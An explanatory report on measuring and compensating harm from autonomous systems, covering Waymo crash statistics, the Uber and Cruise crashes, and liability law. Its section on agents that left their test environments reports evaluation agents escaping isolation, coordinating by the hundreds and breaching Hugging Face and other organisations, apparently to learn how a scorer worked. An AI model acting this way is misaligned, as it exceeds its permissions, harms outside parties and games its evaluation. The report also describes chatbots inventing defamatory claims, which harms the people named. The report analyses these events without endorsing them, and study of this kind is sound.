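To calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents, we also need a measure of exposure, such as the amount of use, and a definition of which events qualify. Suppose newspapers report 20 cases of agents harming outsiders in one year and 60 in the next. The rate of harm tripled if use stayed the same, but fell by 70 per cent if people used agents ten times as much in the second year.

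Public collections of AI incidents usually don't record how many times the systems were used. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes, not to calculate rates. Their examples include a consultancy's report to the Australian government that contained invented references, and an airline chatbot that misstated the rules on bereavement fares. These cases show that such failures happen, but not whether they happen once in a thousand uses or once in a billion.

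Self-driving cars are the best-measured case. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the driverless taxi company Waymo also publishes its mileage.

### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is lower, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

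Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If the cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, by a rough calculation they would have to drive five billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance, and about 43 people would have died by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that cars are safe, as measured by deaths and injuries, before they go on sale.

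By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the bound of 275 million, but the bound applies only if nobody died, and Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Injuries are more common, so conclusions about them are possible much sooner.

### What counts as a crash?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has made an independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024.

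Companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would ignore. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Two of the three reviewers had to agree, and they counted "maybe" as yes.

Whether Waymo's driverless cars appear safer than human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars were in 372 reported crashes of any severity, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83 per cent above the human rate. Only 64 of those crashes seemed serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent below the human rate (with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent). The second comparison is much fairer, though it depends on judgements about short and partly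 censored crash descriptions.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Nobody can repeat this calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage, and so covers every company that files reports. The cost, as it acknowledges, is that it cannot say anything about rates. In the IIHS data, for example, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo car in 20 per cent of Waymo's crashes, while human drivers were hit from behind in 11 per cent of theirs. Waymo's cars were still hit from behind 40 per cent less often per mile.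 The share was higher because other kinds of crash had fallen even further. (The 40 per cent is itself uncertain, and the interval just includes no difference.)

### People outside the car

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the most recent peer-reviewed study that the company cites for its safety figures. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

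Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which anybody was injured, and 95 per cent fewer in which somebody was seriously injured or killed. The second figure means about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These totals include injuries to Waymo's passengers, so they don't isolate harm to third parties. The figures for people on foot or on two wheels come closer to doing so:

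| Crashes involving | Waymo: actual | Waymo: expected of human drivers | Teoh and colleagues: actual | Teoh and colleagues: expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 1 | 2.5 |

Waymo's columns count crashes with an injury up to June 2026, and the IIHS columns count crashes serious enough to report to the police up to 2024. The IIHS counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. For cyclists, they are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from about 60 per cent lower than that of human drivers to almost four times as high. The three groups together had 5 crashes where about 9 were expected, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 5 or fewer about one time in ten, so the difference could easily be luck.

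The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists is strong if one accepts the company's analysis. Independent researchers have not yet confirmed it, but they could check it because Waymo publishes its cars' mileage and the identifying number of every crash it counts.

Liability insurance claims measure harm to outsiders more directly, because they come from people who say the car harmed them or their property. Waymo also collaborated with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of 25 million miles, and reports that it found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury.

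The 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The cars were in none, but at the human rate in the same places they would have been in only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo and IIHS report similar reductions in injuries overall, 82 and 81 per cent respectively, but they use very different benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49.

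Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that the police don't hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. This accounts for nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. But in San Francisco, the correction raises the IIHS figure only from 1.27 to 1.87, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Geography probably explains most of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo uses the county and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

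Waymo and IIHS also count Waymo's injuries differently. Waymo includes every alleged injury, which gives 0.67 per million miles. IIHS left out crashes that seemed too minor to report, such as one where somebody complained of pain but went home, and got 0.28. Comparing Waymo's higher count with the lower human rate from IIHS still gives a reduction of 55 per cent, even though this is unfair to Waymo because it compares all alleged injuries with only those in police records. The finding that Waymo has a lower injury rate than human drivers therefore looks secure, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark.

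Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than safer driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo car to be hurt. This can't explain the whole reduction, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes them the right comparison for the effect of replacing today's traffic, but a car that beats them may still drive worse than an alert person. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo enters later. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, calls the cars safer "on a limited scale".

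### Ten events or one?

Even a count reported with its exposure, such as miles driven, can mislead if the events come in clusters. Suppose a car hands control back to its test driver ten times in a week, each time at the same roadworks. Those ten events are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident about any trend.

Pan and colleagues looked for trends in the disengagements that companies reported to California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month. Assuming the events were independent, this fall was almost twice its standard error, which is weak evidence of improvement. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about double what independent events would produce. After Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of about 5 per cent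 a month to a rise of 1 per cent, so the data no longer clearly showed an improvement.

The trends at Cruise and Pony AI, falls of 7 and 14 per cent a month, remained after the same correction. The correction widens the interval but does not identify the cause of Waymo's extra variation, which could be clustering but could also be a change in routes or in the mix of cars.

### After a software update

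Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo changes its software often and pools the miles from all versions. Littlewood's conservative rule counts only the tests since the last repair, so under it most of the 271.3 million miles would not count towards the version on the road today.

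That rule seems too strict for frequent kinds of harm. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as the human drivers in its benchmark. Over the next two million miles, they would be in about 7.5 injury crashes instead of 1.3. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so a general decline in safety of that size would show up within a week or two.

A fault that causes only rare, severe crashes could go undetected for much longer. If the update raised the rate of serious-injury crashes to the rate for human drivers, two million miles would produce an average of 0.4 such crashes. Even after ten million miles, there would be a 12 per cent chance that none had occurred. Unlike one driver's bad habit, the fault would affect every car with the update.

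Waymo's researchers found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the present 82 per cent, although the software and the cities had changed a great deal in between. This is some indirect evidence that Waymo's process for approving updates works, and it may also work for the next update. The record is weaker evidence about new conditions, because the published comparison leaves out freeways and none of the cities gets much snow.

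### Uber in Tempe, Cruise in San Francisco

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the model never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it never correctly predicted her path.

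Other decisions made it deadly. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid braking for false alarms, and that second used up nearly all the time left once the software recognised the danger. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers had contributed.

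In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The misjudgement was again a model error, but it did harm because the car was designed to pull over after a minor collision. That is usually the safe action, but nobody had made sure that the car would stay still when a person might be underneath it. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars to change this behaviour.

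Cruise also failed to mention the dragging in its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Crash statistics of the kind that IIHS and Waymo use come from these reports, and the regulator can punish an omission only after discovering it.

Neither crash is much help in estimating how often such things happen. But they show that testing the model that recognises pedestrians would have covered only part of the problem, because the one-second delay, the distracted driver and the rule about pulling over were all outside that model.

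### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious public cases of agents harming outsiders in 2026 came from tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR believes the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

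The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible.

The agents were in contact with each other, so this was one event with many participants. The proportion that took part, 700 of 1,200 or 58 per cent, is therefore not an estimate of how many agents in general attack outsiders.

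At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Again, these are counts, and calculating a rate would require knowing the number of comparable runs and checking that no other breaches had been missed.

Pan and colleagues treat such incidents as failures at several levels, much as the Board did with Uber. The agent finds a way out of the test and goes on to affect systems it has no permission to touch. The people running the test have left that way open and notice too late. Instructions and training may make the agent less likely to behave this way, but Pan and colleagues also want controls that don't depend on its behaviour, such as isolated networks, lists of permitted targets and a means of shutting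 everything down.

The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had unauthorised effects on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent. If they were clustered enough to double the variance, as Waymo's disengagements were, the interval would widen to about 3 to 18 per cent.

The conditions were far from ordinary use. Pan and colleagues note that testers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards in this group of cyber evaluations. An agent that reorders flour does not need to look for weaknesses in other people's computers, so the 8 per cent can't be applied to it. An unauthorised effect on the internet may also have harmed no one. For people who run such tests, the figure suggests they should expect an escape unless they block every route out.

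Nobody has a comparable figure for agents in everyday work. Calculating one would require logs that record each harmful event, the number of task-hours or actions, the software version and the permissions in force. Pan and colleagues know of no public collection of such logs. With them, as with cars, it would take about 300,000 tasks without harm to outsiders to claim with 95 per cent confidence that an agent causes such harm in fewer than one task in 100,000.

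Noticing the harm would be harder. A car's sensors register a collision, and people can inspect the damage afterwards. But when the bakery's agent published the wrong phone number, the flour still arrived and the log listed the task as completed. If operators notice only one such harm in ten, they need three million tasks with no observed harm to support the same claim.

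## Can outsiders foresee, explain or recover harm from an opaque system?

The retired teacher whose phone number the bakery's agent published would have wanted a warning before the calls began. Afterwards, she may want an explanation and proof of where the calls came from. Her chances of getting any of these depend on why the system is opaque. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Others are open to inspection, but only people with technical training can understand them. The third kind comes from machine learning itself, because a large learned model can be hard to explain even for the engineers who built it.

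| Source of opacity | Warning beforehand | Reason afterwards | Proof of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Outsiders never see the test results | The operator keeps the logs | A court has to order the operator to hand over records |
| Lack of expertise | Outsiders can't judge the published results | Outsiders can't read the logs | The victim has to pay an expert |
| A mechanism nobody can explain | Developers can't list the failures in advance | Nobody knows why the model produced that output | Repeated runs can show what changes the output, but not why |

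If the teacher suspected the bakery, a court could order it to hand over its logs, and an expert could find the advertisement with her number in it. That would prove what caused the calls, though nobody could say why the model got a digit wrong. But the teacher won't sue if the expert charges £5,000 and a court would value two hundred nuisance calls at £500.

The third kind of opacity is a bigger obstacle when a victim also has to prove carelessness, because she must name a precaution that somebody should have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. This is easy when the error is a wrong phone number, which a short program could have checked against the bakery's records. It is much harder when a model misreads an X-ray, because she would have to show which training images the developer should have added.

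### A reason for a refused phone contract

European data protection law gives some third parties a right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more.

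In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman known as CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a credit agency had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

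These rules deal with secrecy and lack of expertise. For the third kind of opacity, the Court suggested telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by experiment. If CK is told that her score would rise from 40 to 70 if only her address changed, she knows that her address counted against her and can contest it, even if nobody can explain the model's parameters. The answer may still be incomplete, since changing her address and age together could have an effect that neither change has alone.

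The right covers only decisions that a system makes without human involvement and with legal or similarly significant effects on the person. It doesn't help the teacher, because the bakery's agent made no decision about her. Enforcing the right can also be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the Court of Justice didn't rule until February 2025, and the case then returned to Vienna.

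### Why a careful firm may still do too much

Explaining how a harm happened doesn't compensate the victim. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how well different compensation rules prevent accidents. Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only if he took less care than the law requires. Under *strict liability*, he pays for the harm he causes however careful he was.

Suppose each use of an agent is worth 12 to its operator and has a one-in-5,000 chance of costing outsiders 200,000, an expected loss of 40. A safety check that costs the operator 2 halves the chance of an accident to one in 10,000. Each use is then worth 10 to the operator and the expected loss is 20, so it still does more harm than good.

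| Rule | What the operator does | Value to operator | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Uses the agent without the check | 12 | 40 | −28 |
| Negligence | Uses the agent with the check | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Strict liability | Does not use the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a negligence rule, the operator has reason to pay for the check, since skipping it would save 2 but add an expected bill of 40. But once the operator has done the check, it owes nothing if an accident happens. The remaining loss of 20 falls on outsiders, so the operator has no financial reason to consider that loss when deciding how often to use the agent. In Shavell's example, drivers who take due care still drive too much, because a court considers how carefully they drove and not whether the trip was worth making.

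Strict liability doesn't stop worthwhile uses in this model. Suppose the operator has 1,000 possible uses a day, with values spread evenly from 0 to 40, and each causes an expected loss of 20. Under negligence, it goes ahead with all of them, gaining 20,000 and causing an expected loss of 20,000. Under strict liability, it goes ahead only with the 500 worth more than 20, which bring in 15,000 and cause an expected loss of 10,000, for a net gain of 5,000. If the operator sells the service to others, its price rises by 20, and customers who value it at less than the new price stop buying.

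Negligence also gives firms little reason to take precautions that nobody can prove were missing. Suppose better training data would cost 3 per use and halve the remaining expected loss, from 20 to 10. A victim who can't see the training data can't show that it was inadequate, so under negligence the firm doesn't spend the 3. Under strict liability it would, because it would save 10. Opacity therefore strengthens the case for strict liability, especially if courts accept passing every test as due care.

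The comparison changes when victims can also reduce the risk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can then give both sides the right incentives, because each side would need to bear the whole loss. If only careful victims are compensated, they still have no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to risk. The teacher could not have done anything about the calls, but a company whose servers an agent breaks into may have left an obvious security hole open, which is a reason to reduce its compensation.

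### When the firm cannot pay

So far the operator has been able to pay the full 200,000. If it has less, it can lose only what it has, and the rules work differently:

| Operator's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Does not use the agent | Uses it with the check |
| 50,000 | Uses it with the check | Uses it with the check |
| 15,000 | Uses it without the check | Uses it with the check |
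| 5,000 | Uses it without the check | Uses it without the check |

If the operator has assets of 50,000, its expected bill under strict liability is only 5 per use, so using the agent is profitable again. If it has only 15,000, the check costs 2 but reduces the expected bill only from 3 to 1.5, so the operator skips it. Under negligence it still does the check, because this removes the whole expected bill of 3. Negligence can therefore encourage care better than strict liability when firms have little money, provided a court can tell whether they did the check. With no liability, insolvency makes no difference, because the operator never had to pay.

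A firm's expected bill under strict liability also falls when victims can't trace the harm. If only one in ten discovers who caused it, the bill drops from 20 to 2. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: inability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, administrative costs, and whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk. A regulator can demand the check in advance, even from a firm with no money, but it has to know which check to demand.

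Compulsory insurance is another option. The insurer would pay the victim, and a premium of about 20 per use would make the operator consider the full loss. To set that premium, the insurer needs an estimate of the failure rate, and nobody has one for agents in everyday work.

### Foreseeability, cause and intent

A negligence claim usually requires the harm to have been foreseeable. Huberman warns that harm from machines that learn may not be traceable to any wrongful act by their designers, manufacturers or users. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) raises a similar problem for legal tests that depend on what somebody intended or caused.

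Unpredictability matters less when a court describes the harm broadly. Anyone could have predicted that a language model would sometimes miscopy a number, even if not which digit the bakery's agent would get wrong. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody expected hundreds of agents in a test to join an attack on another company. The next developer would struggle to argue this after the published reports on Hugging Face. Public incident reports can therefore help later victims prove that a harm was foreseeable.

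Proving causation means showing that the careless act caused the system's behaviour and that this behaviour caused the harm. Logs are often enough to establish the second step. Testing the first directly would require retraining the model with the missing precaution to see whether the failure disappeared, which few victims could afford. The model's developer, the company that built the agent and the bakery could also each blame the others.

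Some legal claims also depend on intent or knowledge. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that this is less of a problem than it looks, because courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind and routinely infer intent from conduct or attribute it for practical reasons. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine's lack of a mind makes the law unworkable, but it leaves open whose knowledge should count when a model produces a false statement that no employee has seen.

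### Strict liability or ordinary negligence?

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for stricter rules. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two gaps in current US law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award *punitive damages* (paid on top of compensation) only in limited circumstances. He proposes strict liability and wider use of punitive damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he adds compulsory insurance and a safety fund funded partly by punitive damages. He is highly confident in his account of existing law but says his proposals are much more controversial.

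American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) objects to the second condition. That condition would make it harder to argue for strict liability for AI agents as they became more common, even though a million agents can do more total harm than ten.

Punitive damages are meant to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for. As Weil explains in Noema, once the compensation would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could be. Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing 100 billion in harm, and its developer could pay at most 1 billion. The expected harm is 10 million a year, but the developer's expected bill is only 100,000. If the weakness behind that risk also has a one-in-ten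 chance each year of causing a small accident, a court could add 100 million in punitive damages for that accident. This would cost the developer an average of 10 million a year, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

The court needs to know the probability to set punitive damages correctly. If it assumes one in 10,000 and the true figure is one in a million, the damages are 100 times too high. No ordinary test could distinguish these two probabilities, so the court would have to rely on expert judgement.

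Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung prefer a smaller role for lawsuits, mainly to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. The two views are partly compatible, since Weil also accepts that compensation after harm has limits and that other policies may need to supplement it.

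The main economic argument for ordinary negligence is that strict liability can deter useful systems. Suppose a hospital's agent detects outbreaks early, and each use is worth 10 to the hospital and 15 to people who pay nothing for it. If the expected loss from each use is 20, the net benefit is 5. But under strict liability the hospital would not use the agent, because it would bear the whole loss and gain only 10.

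A stricter liability rule for AI alone can also push people towards a more dangerous alternative. Suppose a taxi ride with a careful human driver causes outsiders an expected loss of 40 pence, and a driverless ride causes 20. If only the driverless company is strictly liable, its fare rises by 20 pence while the human driver's stays the same, so some passengers will switch to the more dangerous ride. Strict liability is most attractive where victims can't protect themselves, the operator gets most of the benefit, and the same rule applies to whatever the system replaces.

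### What European law will cover

The European Union has chosen liability without fault for some kinds of harm. Its product liability directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A victim can claim against the maker of the finished product, the maker of a faulty component, or both. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supplied it non-commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

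The victim doesn't have to be a customer, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless car can claim. She has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a warning label alone does not make it safe. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or it obviously malfunctions in normal use. They must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind such defects typically cause.

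Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim then needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can challenge all of these presumptions. A victim who wants the manufacturer's documents must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible.

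This is not strict liability in Shavell's sense, because a product can cause harm without being defective. If a court decides that the public should expect one accident in 10,000 uses, the manufacturer pays nothing for that accident. Manufacturers can also avoid liability through the *development risks defence*, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), member states can depart from this defence only under tight conditions. But the directive's preamble says that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile that statement with the defence.

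The directive doesn't cover many of the harms to outsiders discussed here. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Companies can't claim, so it would not help Hugging Face. The teacher could claim only if the calls caused medically recognised damage to her mental health. Member states may set up a scheme to compensate people when the manufacturer is insolvent, but they don't have to.

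The new rules apply to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them, which can happen through a software update or continued learning. Each member state must pass its own legislation, and Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), but the proposal is still under consultation.

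A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid concern about over-regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules therefore still depend mostly on national law, which may require them to prove fault without the new presumptions.

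### False statements about people who never used the chatbot

A ChatGPT user received an answer falsely stating that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in the US state of Georgia and lost in May 2025. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* reports that the court gave two main reasons. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was negligent, since OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

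The second reason illustrates the gap that Shavell described. If OpenAI took due care, the people whom the remaining errors concern bear the harm. The first reason is also a problem for third parties, because the warning went to the user and not to Walters. It may have protected him if the user disbelieved the statement, but other users may ignore it.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a suit against Google, whose AI products he says falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google doesn't claim that the statements are true. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether Google is liable, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether the alleged facts are conceivable, a lower standard than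 federal courts use.

Starbuck has to show that other people saw the statements. He says that at least two people approached him about them, and that Google's AI output a figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false information about him. Google objects that he can't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its figure. The judge declined to resolve that at this stage. The objection seems strong, since a chatbot that can invent a crime can just as easily invent a number about itself. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and a court can order Google to disclose them.

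A public figure suing for libel in the United States also has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Starbuck's theory for proving this relies on what Google's chatbot allegedly wrote about the company's knowledge. Calvert (2026) calls the theory "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Evidence that Google ignored earlier complaints would be more convincing.

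By June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) had counted nine such libel claims in US courts. The two newest came from Sergii Grybniak, who had settled a case with a US financial regulator without admitting fraud. He alleges that AI products from Google and X wrongly said a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. A judge can compare those statements with the court records without knowing how the models work, but Grybniak's lawyers may still have to prove the companies were at fault.
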